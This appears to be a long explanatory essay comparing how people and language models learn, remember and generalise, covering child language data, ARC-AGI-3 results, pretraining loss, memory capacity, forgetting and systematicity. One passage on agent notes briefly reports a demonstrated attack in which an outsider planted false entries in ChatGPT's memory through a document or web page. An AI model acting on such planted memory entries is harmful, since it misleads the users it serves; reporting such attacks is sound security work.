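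Frank is collecting more video of this kind in the BabyView study, which he discussed on a Stanford Engineering podcast. Young children in the study wear head cameras as they go about their day. In the project's first results, vision models improved as they received more of the footage but still did worse than models trained on tidy collections of photographs. This was discouraging for anyone who hoped that a child's view was what the models lacked.

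### Does evolution count as training?

Frank's 2023 paper offers three possible explanations for the gap: children may start with concepts already in place, they connect words with sight and the other senses, and they learn in conversation with people who respond to them. Each is also a possible objection to the word count, because if a child has other sources of information, 100 million words is only part of the child's data.

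Any concepts a newborn starts with come from evolution. Its brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, while a language model starts from random numbers. On this view, pre-training has to supply what a child gets from both evolution and childhood, which is why Karpathy has called it "crappy evolution". A fair comparison of how much experience each needs would then have to include the experience of all the child's ancestors.

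The usual reply is that the genome is too small to hold much of that experience. Its roughly 3 billion letters, at 2 bits each, come to about 750 megabytes, while a trillion-parameter model fills 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter. The genome also couldn't list the brain's wiring. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so listing the targets of 100 trillion connections would take around 600,000 times as many bits as the genome has. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck".

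The limit on what people could have inherited from evolution is even tighter for language. Chimpanzees do not learn to talk, and the human genome differs from theirs by about 35 million single letters, which could be listed in a few tens of megabytes. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so evolution can't have prepared anyone for spelling or computer programming.

The genome is too small to hold a large store of inherited facts, but it could hold an inherited way of learning, which might take up very little room. The program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the model it produces. Zador concludes that animals depend heavily on inherited rules for wiring the brain, which have to be compact and general to fit in the genome. A few of these rules, for instance to follow faces and to expect solid objects to keep existing, could save an infant a lot of trial and error.

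In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated how much data a child takes in through sight. He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, which comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes at roughly 4 bytes per token. By this count, the child has received about eight times as much data as the model.

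Bytes from the eye are a poor measure of experience, however, because each moment looks almost exactly like the one before. Blind children also learn to talk without visual input. Erin Campbell and colleagues (2024) compared the vocabularies of 40 blind children with those of more than 6,500 sighted ones. The blind children were about half a year behind on average, with wide variation, but they knew much the same kinds of words. Sight evidently helps at the start, but if it replaced trillions of words, blind children would probably be much further behind. Touch, hearing and the company of other people might still replace those words, since blind children have all three.

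Conversation is the hardest of the three to assess. Attention from an adult clearly affects which words a child picks up. A model doesn't need this help, because it processes every token it is given. Conversation could still help by supplying the right example when the learner needs it. But Marisa Casillas and colleagues found that adults in a Tseltal Mayan village in Mexico addressed young children for less than four minutes an hour, and the children still reached the early milestones of speech at the usual ages.

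These explanations address why children need so few words to learn a language. Whichever is right, an engineer who wants a model to learn a language from little written material has the same problem. For most predictions, it is more useful to compare how much further experience an adult and a trained model each need to learn a new task, when both already have a lot of experience.

### Learning from a few examples

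People can learn a lot from little experience. Someone shown a card game for ten minutes can usually play it, though badly. Models can do something similar through in-context learning, which OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* dates to GPT-3, a 2020 model. In-context learning doesn't change the model's parameters, so it doesn't risk catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills that can follow when developers train a network on something new.

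Google's report on Gemini 1.5 (2024) directly compares the model with a person learning Kalamang, a New Guinea language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Given a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences in its context window, the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that almost all the benefit of the grammar book came from its translated example sentences. The explanations of grammar helped very little, though a human student would probably expect to learn something from them.

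The ARC-AGI tests are designed to measure this sort of learning without help from language or general knowledge. Chollet (2026) introduced the third version, in which the player gets an unfamiliar turn-based game with no instructions and has to discover by experiment what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, defines efficiency as how well a player converts information from the game into a working strategy, and in practice measures it by counting the player's actions.

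The Decoder explains that the original score for a level was the human number of actions divided by the machine's, then squared. A machine that took 20 actions where the human standard was 10 scored (10 ÷ 20)², or 25 per cent. The standard was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this standard proved too strict, because one unlucky choice early in a game could spoil the score of someone who then played perfectly. The standard is now the median number of actions among people who finished the level.

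In March 2026 people could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. Later that year OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its highest effort setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

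The result depended a good deal on the software around the model. Astra reached 99.9 per cent when OpenAI's system preserved its reasoning from one turn to the next. Its best score was 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The parameters were the same in both cases, so part of what looks like learning ability comes from what the software preserves between turns.

Astra also did a great deal of computing for each action, which the score leaves out. Its runs with the fuller memory cost between $17,000 and $24,000. ARC Prize calculates that the energy a human brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. The games are also small and closed, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is not true of most workplaces. Still, Astra needed fewer trials than people to learn something unfamiliar, so it is no longer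 true that machines always need more.

### What identical copies can share

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues that comparing one person with one model misses the greatest advantage of digital learners. Developers can run thousands of copies of the same network, train each on different material, and share what each copy learns with all the others.

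The method is routine in large training runs:

1. Every copy starts with the same parameters.
2. Each copy reads a different batch of text and computes a small adjustment to every parameter.
3. The computers average the adjustments and apply the same average to all the copies, which are then identical again.

This works because a given parameter does the same job in every copy. People can't do it, because no two brains are wired the same way, and the strength of a connection in one would be useless in another. A teacher can only produce sentences and hope that the student's brain changes to make similar sentences more likely. Hinton likens this to distillation, in which developers train one network to imitate another's outputs.

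He estimates that a typical sentence contains about 100 bits. Each time copies of a trillion-parameter model share a full set of adjustments, at 16 bits per parameter, they exchange 16 trillion bits. At 39 bits a second, the higher of the estimates given earlier, speech would take about 13,000 years to convey as much.

The contrast is real but smaller than the numbers suggest, because most of those bits contain very little knowledge. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers described DiLoCo, a training method in which groups of machines exchanged adjustments about 500 times less often and produced a model that was about as good. A short sentence can also be very valuable, as when "The bridge is out" takes few bits to send but saves someone a long drive.

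Training copies of a network in parallel and pooling their adjustments doesn't improve sample efficiency. Averaging the adjustments from 1,000 batches gives the same result as one network computing its adjustment from all 1,000 together. The copies finish sooner, but together they process just as much text. Pooling does let every copy benefit from text that only one of them processed, whereas a surgeon who has performed 10,000 operations can't pass that experience directly to a trainee.

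Today's assistants generally don't learn from one another all the time, though people sometimes take Hinton's point to mean that they do. Their parameters stay fixed while they are in use, so information from one copy's conversations reaches the others only if somebody passes it on or the developer includes it in later training.

### A faster fall in prediction error

If machines were becoming more sample efficient, the improvement might show up in pre-training loss, the average penalty for failing to predict the next token. In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for its models since GPT-3.5, measured on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A more recent model, which began solving important open problems in mathematics, scored about 0.76. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability a model assigned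 to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of the 13 published models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

That could mean that the models learn more from each token, or that OpenAI spent more on computing. A formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to several hundred models in 2022 helps to separate the possibilities:

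loss = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss from the part of the text that no model could predict. A developer can lower the loss with a bigger network or more text, both of which take more computing. Halving the last term by adding text alone takes about 12 times as many tokens. Better methods can also reduce A and B, so that the same network and text give a lower loss.

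OpenAI's graph shows loss against time, and without N and D nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, with a smaller part from AI automating the work. Gains from sample efficiency and from computing also overlap, because a company can use more computing to train a larger network, which generally learns more from each token. The acceleration is therefore weak evidence about the gap between models and children.

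Some of the improvement may come from better text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of the public methods and public text collections of 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If that holds for large models, much of the extra learning per token comes from better text, and a smaller part from better designs and methods. But they worked at a tiny fraction of commercial scale, and their data end before the acceleration begins.

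Some people doubt the graph itself. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. But that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't easily explain a break in 2026. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

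A lower loss does not translate directly into skill, either. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902) but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general ability, according to Kaplan's figures as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

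### Why apprenticeships are a poor guide

How long people take to learn a skill doesn't reliably predict how soon machines will learn it, though people often expect machines to acquire the quick ones first. Medicine takes people years of study, but in 2023 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft found that GPT-4, with no special medical training, beat the pass mark for the US medical licensing exam by more than 20 points. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, as LeCun often points out, while companies building self-driving cars have needed millions of miles on the road and far more in simulation.

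How long a person takes to learn something depends on what they already know and how quickly they can gather experience. Either may be completely different for a machine. At ten games a day, a person would need more than 1,300 years to play the 4.9 million games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself in three days. The program was a very inefficient learner by human standards, but this hardly mattered because each game took so little time and money. Where each attempt is slow or expensive, as with testing a new drug or repairing a customer's roof, the same inefficiency could delay a machine's learning by years.

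To predict when a machine will learn a skill, it makes more sense to ask how much relevant text or recorded practice exists, whether a computer can generate more, and whether it can tell good attempts from bad ones without human judgement. For example, the number of walls a robot can practise on is a better guide to when it will be able to plaster one than the length of a plasterer's apprenticeship. The answers still don't provide a date. OpenAI acknowledges that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which level of loss, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 per cent to nearly 100 within a year.

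## How much can people and machines remember, and what do they forget?

Psychologists distinguish working memory, which holds a few things for several seconds while a person uses them, from long-term memory, which can hold a childhood address for seventy years. A language model's rough counterparts are its context window, which holds the text of the current session, and its parameters, which hold what it learned in training. Both are very large by human standards, but they fail in ways we wouldn't expect from a person's memory.

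### Seven items, or about four

In 1956, the psychologist George Miller made famous the finding that people who hear a list of unrelated digits once can repeat about seven of them. He had expected the limit to be a fixed quantity of information. A decimal digit contains about 3.3 bits, so seven digits contain about 23. A word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 contains about 10 bits, so a 23-bit limit would allow only two or three words, but people could repeat about five.

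Miller concluded that working memory holds a certain number of familiar units, or chunks, however much information each one contains. A beginner in Morse code hears every dot and dash separately, but with practice starts to hear letters, then words and phrases, and can remember a much longer message in the same number of chunks. Sidney Smith tested the idea by teaching people to rename groups of binary digits, such as 5 for 101. After five or ten minutes of study, they could all repeat longer strings of ones and zeros than before.

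More recent estimates are lower than seven. *The Magical Mystery Four* (Cowan, 2010) puts the central limit at three to five meaningful items in young adults. Much of the gap between seven and four comes from what the experimenter counts as an item. The twelve digits 911 007 101 123, an example from *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, are only four chunks to someone who recognises the groups. The material also matters, since people can hold about eight digits but only one or two shaded cubes. Silent rehearsal helps too, and people recall about three chunks when experimenters prevent it, according to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*.

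### A million tokens

A context window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, 150,000 times as many as the five in Miller's example. But Bostrom warns, in the extract reproduced by AI Impacts, that comparing human working memory directly with a computer's RAM would be misleading, and the same is true of a context window. Someone who finishes a detective novel still remembers the butler's alibi from chapter two, although it left working memory hours ago. The context window serves as working memory, recent long-term memory and a book open for reference. It also keeps the exact wording, which people rarely do.

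However, a model that can hold a text may not be able to use it. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts of between 8,000 and a million tokens. On average, the overall score was 24 per cent lower when it included every length up to a million tokens than when it included only lengths up to 128,000. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell the least, by 8.5 per cent, and GLM-4.7's fell the most, by 60.5 per cent. Some of the worst results occurred because the test software cut the middle out of any text that was too long for a model's window, so the model never received that part.

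That can't explain the results of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which accepts a million tokens. Its score fell from 85 to 50 on a retrieval test in which the model has to find the reply to a particular one of eight very similar requests in a long conversation. But it scored 98 at learning a classification task from a long list of labelled examples. This is probably because many of the examples help with classification, whereas retrieval depends on one passage among several that look almost the same.

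A model's accuracy can fall well before its input reaches a million tokens. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found that accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points. Most of the models also made up more answers when the text was longer. GLM 4.5 Air's fabrication rate rose from about 3 to 12 per cent.

A simplified calculation shows one way this can happen. As a model processes a token, it gives each token in the text so far a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose that one token is relevant and has a raw score 10 points higher than each of the *n* others. The standard formula gives it this weight:

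e¹⁰ ÷ (e¹⁰ + *n*)

The relevant token gets 73 per cent of the weight when there are 8,000 other tokens, but about 2 per cent when there are a million. The effect is usually milder in real models, because they do many such calculations in parallel and can learn to produce larger gaps in score.

Engineers can reduce the problem by having the model first select the relevant parts of its input. *MSA* (2026) describes a model that does this. Its question-answering score fell by only 8.8 per cent as the input grew from 16,000 to 100 million tokens, while the score of the ordinary model it was based on had collapsed by the time the input reached 512,000 tokens. But the test mostly rewards finding the right passage, so a model that does well on it may still fail to combine information from many passages.

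The position of information in a text also affects how well a model uses it. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a stack of documents, only one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document was near the beginning or end of the stack. People who memorise a word list show the same pattern, but they can't look back at the list, whereas the models had the whole text in front of them. A lawyer with a contract open finds a clause on page 40 as reliably as one on page 1, but a model's answer may depend on both the length of the contract and the position of the clause.

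### What a person keeps

How much a person remembers in the long term is harder to measure, because nobody knows how the brain encodes a memory. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, instead compared the material people studied with what they later remembered. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains the method. Experimenters had shown people text and pictures, or played them words and music, and tested them minutes or days later. The tests often used multiple-choice questions, which can detect even a vague memory. Landauer corrected the scores for lucky guesses, often by using the scores of people who had never seen the material. He then converted the result into bits and divided by the time spent studying.

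Landauer found that people store close to 2 bits a second in memory for every kind of material he tested. That is plausible if people think and act at about 10 bits a second, as Zheng and Meister estimate. Over 70 years of 16-hour days, 2 bits a second comes to about 3 billion bits, or 370 megabytes. Landauer's own estimates, which also took account of measured rates of forgetting, were around a billion bits. Merkle considers them accurate only to about a factor of ten, and notes that they leave out skills such as riding a bicycle.

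A billion bits seems very little compared with what people remembered in the most impressive memory experiments. Standing (1973), in *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, showed five students 10,000 photographs over five days, for five seconds each. He then showed them 160 pairs, each with one old picture and one new, and asked which looked more familiar. They made 27.2 mistakes on average. Guesses are right half the time, so 27.2 mistakes imply about 54.4 guesses, which means the students remembered about 66 per cent of the pictures, or 6,600. As Standing showed more pictures, the proportion remembered fell slowly, but the number remembered kept rising, and he found no ceiling.

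Standing's old and new pictures usually looked quite different, so a rough idea of each might have been enough to tell them apart. In a harder test, *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008) showed people 2,500 objects for three seconds each over five and a half hours. They then showed pairs of pictures and asked which one people had seen before. People chose correctly 92 per cent of the time when the other picture showed a different kind of object, and still managed 88 per cent when it showed another object of the same kind and 87 per cent when it showed the same object in a different state or pose.

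These experiments are consistent with Landauer's estimate. Brady and colleagues applied his method to their own results and got 17.8 bits per object. That is 44,500 bits for 2,500 objects, or again about 2 bits a second over the five and a half hours. But the method counts only the bits needed to tell the items apart, so it would give the same answer for coloured letters as for landscapes if people remembered them equally well. The amount of visual detail in memory could be much larger.

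### Counting the synapses

The other approach is to count the brain's parts. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how much one synapse can store. They used the pairs of synapses that a nerve fibre sometimes forms on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in a pair receive the same signals, so if experience sets the size of a synapse precisely, the two should be the same size.

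In 17 such pairs from rats, the two sizes were nearly identical, with a typical variation of about 8 per cent. Across all the synapses measured, the largest was 60 times the size of the smallest. About 26 distinguishable sizes fit within that range, and since larger synapses are stronger, Bartol and colleagues inferred 26 levels of strength. The base-2 logarithm of 26 is 4.7, so each synapse could store 4.7 bits. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* uses a different method and estimates 1.9 to 3.4 bits.

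At 4.7 bits each, 100 trillion synapses could store 470 trillion bits, or about 59 terabytes. The number of synapses is uncertain. *On human nanoscale synaptome* considers a range of 30 billion to 138 billion neurons, with 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron, which would give between 30 trillion and about 4,000 trillion synapses.

Even with an exact count of the bits stored in a person's synapses, we would not know how much that person can remember. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that only an ideal observer who could inspect each synapse directly would recover all those bits, whereas a brain has to retrieve a memory through the firing of noisy neurons. Many synapses probably duplicate one another, and many help with seeing, walking or breathing.

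### What a model keeps

Researchers can measure how much a language model stores more directly, because they can control everything it learns. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented large numbers of people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, and trained models on their biographies. The researchers knew exactly how much information these facts contained. For example, a birth city chosen at random from 200 contains 7.6 bits. From the accuracy of each model's answers, they calculated the least information it could have stored. Models of different sizes and designs all reached about 2 bits per parameter.

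In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so a model could predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's figure because it includes anything that makes a string easier to predict, whereas they counted facts that a model could give in answer to a question. Neither figure holds for every set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter in a different one.

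At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters can store 2 trillion bits. That is 2,000 times Landauer's figure for a person, but less than half a per cent of the 470 trillion bits that the brain's synapses could hold. The two comparisons give opposite rankings because Landauer measured what people could show they remembered, while the synapse figure counts the states the synapses could take. The table compares measures of the same kind, using the usual 16 bits of computer storage for each parameter.

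| What is counted | Human brain | Model with a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Possible states of the hardware | 470 trillion bits, from Bartol and colleagues' figure | 16 trillion bits |
| Knowledge that tests can detect | about 1 billion bits, from Landauer | up to 2 trillion bits, from Allen-Zhu and Li's figure |

The brain has about 30 times as much hardware as the model, but the model can hold about 2,000 times as many testable facts. Landauer speculated that people retrieve facts so flexibly and creatively because the brain has far more hardware than it needs for storage. Nobody has shown this, but it would fit the figures in the table.

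The 2 trillion bits are a best case. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to store 2 bits per parameter, and stored only 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless, capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a further factor of 20. Even at a twentieth of a bit per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would hold 50 times Landauer's estimate.

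A model's need for repetition matters more for predicting its behaviour than the total amount it can remember. A person can hear once that a friend has moved to Leeds and remember it for years. A model may know thousands of minor treaties that people have written about repeatedly, but get a village library's opening hours wrong because they appeared on only one web page. When a model can't look things up, it is safer to judge whether it will get a fact right by how often that fact appears in print than by whether it knows more obscure facts, as we normally would with a person.

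### Learning one thing and losing another

A model's store of facts is also easy to damage. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on 17 sums that involved adding one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and the same sums reversed. Once it had learned them all, they trained it on the sums that involved adding two. It learned these too, but even a single round of the new training badly disrupted its answers to the old sums, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

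McCloskey and Cohen also simulated an experiment in which people learned one list of word pairs and then a second list that paired each first word with a new word. The people still remembered about half of the first list after learning the second, but the network lost almost all of it.

A neural network can forget old facts as it learns new ones because the same parameters help store many different facts. Training on 7 + 2 adjusts those parameters to improve the answer to 7 + 2, and if 7 + 1 no longer appears in the training data, nothing penalises changes that make its answer worse. Mixing the old sums with the new ones largely solves the problem, but the developer then has to keep the old data and spend time training on it again.

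In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids this with two learning systems. The hippocampus records new experiences quickly, using patterns of activity that overlap very little. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly and stores general knowledge in overlapping patterns, as an artificial network does. The hippocampus replays recent experiences to the neocortex, especially during sleep, so that the neocortex takes in new memories gradually, mixed with older ones.

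The best-known evidence is the case of Henry Molaison. In 1953, surgeons removed much of his hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy. He kept many memories from before the operation and could still learn new skills with practice, but he formed almost no new memories of facts or events. The theory explains this well, since he had lost the fast system and still had the slow one. A language model with fixed parameters resembles him in one respect. Its parameters hold a great deal of information about the time before its training ended, and it can follow a conversation that fits in its context window, but it retains nothing from that conversation afterwards.

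Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues at Google reported in 2022 that pre-trained networks forget much less than networks trained from scratch, and that larger ones forget less than smaller ones. Post-training would hardly be possible if each new stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* therefore overstates the problem when it calls catastrophic forgetting as inevitable in large language models as it was in the first toy networks.

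### Models that keep learning

Several research groups have tried to build models that keep learning after release, which is called continual learning. One of the clearest results came in 2025 from Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta, who gave a model a large pool of memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. To teach the model a new fact, they changed only the slots that the fact used heavily and other text seldom used. The model learned new facts as well as it did with ordinary training, but its score on a test of older knowledge fell by 11 per cent instead of 89 per cent.

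Researchers at Google took the two-system theory further in a 2025 design called Hope, whose parts update at several speeds. SEAL, a system developed at MIT, learned to write study notes on a new passage and then train on them. Its score on questions about the passage, answered without the text, was 47 per cent, compared with 33.5 per cent after ordinary training. But SEAL still forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. In January 2026 another group that included MIT researchers described a method in which a model shown a worked example teaches the same model without the example. Their model learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones.

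Continual learning already works in some narrower industrial systems. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that predict when machines at Bosch will need maintenance. The data covered 25 product configurations over five years, and it was often impractical to store all the old sensor readings for retraining. Continual learning cut cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent compared with other methods. However, these models had one well-defined job, and later events showed whether each prediction was right. An AI assistant talks with millions of people about all kinds of subjects, and many of the things they tell it are false.

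People in the industry disagree about how hard it will be to achieve continual learning. Transformer reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfactory solution in 2026. The assistants on sale in late 2026 still generally run on fixed parameters. Companies also have a practical reason to keep them fixed, because a model that changed every day could behave differently from the one they tested before release.

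### The reversal curse

Even when a model has kept a fact, it may be able to recall it only when asked in one direction. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of celebrities, and it was right 79 per cent of the time. When they named the parent and asked for the famous child, it was right 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

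GPT-4 might have seen more text that started from the celebrity. To rule this out, Berglund and colleagues invented people and trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". The models could then say what Barrington had directed, but when asked who directed the film, they were no more likely to give her name than a random one. The researchers called this the reversal curse.

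Language models can learn a fact in one direction and fail to recall it in the other, because training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A but does not directly make A more probable after B. People also find some things easier to recall in one direction, such as the alphabet. But it would be very odd for someone to know who their dentist is and be unable to say what that person does for a living.

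The curse affects facts stored in a model's parameters. If the sentence about Barrington is in the context window, the model can easily answer questions about it in either direction. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues at Meta largely removed the curse by training on text both forwards and in reverse. LLaDA, a 2025 model that fills in blanks in any order instead of writing from left to right, beat GPT-4o at supplying the previous line of a poem.

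Users of current assistants seldom notice the problem because well-known facts appear in both directions in the training text, and an assistant that can search the web will find many of the others. A model that reasons before answering can also list likely candidates and check each one. The weakness probably remains for obscure facts that appear in only one order in the training text. A correct answer to one question is therefore weaker evidence than usual that the model can answer the reverse question.

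### Starting each session afresh

Many everyday predictions about people depend on them having one continuous memory. If a manager reprimands an employee for sending a report without checking it, both will remember, and the employee will probably be more careful next time. A model may also apologise and promise to check every report in future. That promise would be some evidence of a change in a person, but if the model has fixed parameters and no stored notes, it won't affect the model's behaviour after the session ends.

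A developer may choose to use the conversation as training data, and the reprimand could then affect every copy of the next model months later. The user who complained may never see the result.

Memory also affects concern for reputation. A plumber knows that overcharging one household may lose them the whole street's business. A model that starts each conversation afresh doesn't remember how it treated the last customer and won't remember this one, so it has no such history to protect. Training can still make it honest out of habit, which doesn't require remembering any particular occasion. The lack of memory removes only one of the usual reasons to expect good behaviour, and it also removes some reasons to expect bad behaviour, such as a grudge against a user who was rude the day before.

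Many agents can now store their own notes, so a reprimand can have a lasting effect if the agent writes it down, the software retrieves it and the model acts on it. Any of these steps can fail. For example, the software might not retrieve the note "check reports before sending" when the next task is called a "summary". Notes also leave a lot out, which may be why GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 with notes alone.

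Notes also differ from a person's memories in that other people can edit them. A user can delete the record of a mistake, and a company can give one model's notes to its successor, so that the successor has a written history of things it never did. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an outsider could plant false entries in ChatGPT's memory through a document or web page that a user asked it to process, and that these entries affected later conversations.

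Predicting whether an agent will repeat yesterday's mistake requires knowing what text it will receive today. The agent has a good chance of following a correction saved in a file that the software loads every time. If the correction is only in yesterday's conversation, the agent will probably repeat the mistake, even if it apologized.

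## Are machines more or less flexible with language than people?

A flexible speaker can combine familiar words in new ways, switch between languages, and learn a new one from little material. People combine words almost effortlessly, but most adults find it hard to learn a new language. Language models can write in far more languages than any person, but researchers have argued for nearly forty years about whether neural networks combine words as reliably as people do.

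### If John loves the girl

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that any native English speaker who knows how to say that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity. Someone who had only memorised a phrase book would lack it, and might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

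Their explanation is that people build sentences, and thoughts, out of parts. For example, "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, "loves" is a verb, and a sentence can consist of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase. Anyone who knows this can form all four combinations, including "John loves John". A neural network learns statistical associations instead, and nothing in its basic design requires it to use the same parts for "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", so it could in principle handle one and fail on the other.

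Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically by implementing a system of rules, much as a computer chip does. But they objected that networks give us no reason to expect systematic behaviour, whereas a mind that works with parts and rules could hardly avoid it.

### Learning to jump twice

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the argument with an experiment called SCAN. A network had to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions (JUMP JUMP). The language had 13 words and allowed 20,910 commands. When the researchers trained networks on a random 80 per cent of the commands and tested them on the rest, the best network got 99.8 per cent right.

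The networks did much worse on harder tests. After training on commands that needed up to 22 actions, the best network got only 20.8 per cent right on those that needed 24 to 48. In another test, the training commands included "jump" only on its own but used the other verbs in every kind of combination, such as "walk twice" and "run opposite left". A child who can walk twice and has just learned to jump can also jump twice, but the best network carried out only 1.2 per cent of the new commands containing "jump".

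Even the successes had odd gaps. One network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Lake and Baroni also gave a translation network 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" paired with the French "je suis daxiste". It then translated only one of eight simple variations correctly, and it failed on "you are daxy".

These networks could learn to combine a new word, but they needed many more examples than a person would. With 32 different combinations of "jump" in the training set, accuracy on the remaining combinations rose to 88.4 per cent. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) found that SCAN did not always capture the kind of generalisation it was designed to test.

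Large language models later solved the version with longer sequences. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a prompt with eight examples of breaking long commands into short ones and 14 of translating commands into actions. This method scored 99.7 per cent, while a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the task scored 8.2 per cent, according to *Induced Natural Language Rationales and Interleaved Markup Tokens Enable Extrapolation* (2022). Whether a model seems systematic can therefore depend heavily on whether someone has shown it how to break the problem into parts.

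### A network that matched people

Before this study, nobody had carefully measured how systematic people are on this kind of task. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) gave 25 people 14 examples of an invented language and asked them to interpret ten new instructions. Some words stood for coloured circles, and others changed what came before or after them. If "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant "three times", then "dax fep" meant three red circles. People gave exactly the right answer 80.7 per cent of the time, and 72.5 per cent of the time when the answer had to be longer than any in the examples.

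Lake and Baroni trained the tiny network, which had 1.4 million parameters, on 100,000 small puzzles. Each puzzle had its own invented rules, so memorising a word's meaning in one did not help with the next. The network had to learn how to work out meanings from examples. It scored 82.4 per cent on the human test and 77.8 per cent on the longer answers. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as treating every word as the name of one circle. This resemblance is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had deliberately included human-style mistakes in the training answers.

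The same method almost eliminated errors on the "jump" test but failed completely on SCAN's longer sequences. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that their network could not automatically generalise in ways it had not been trained to.

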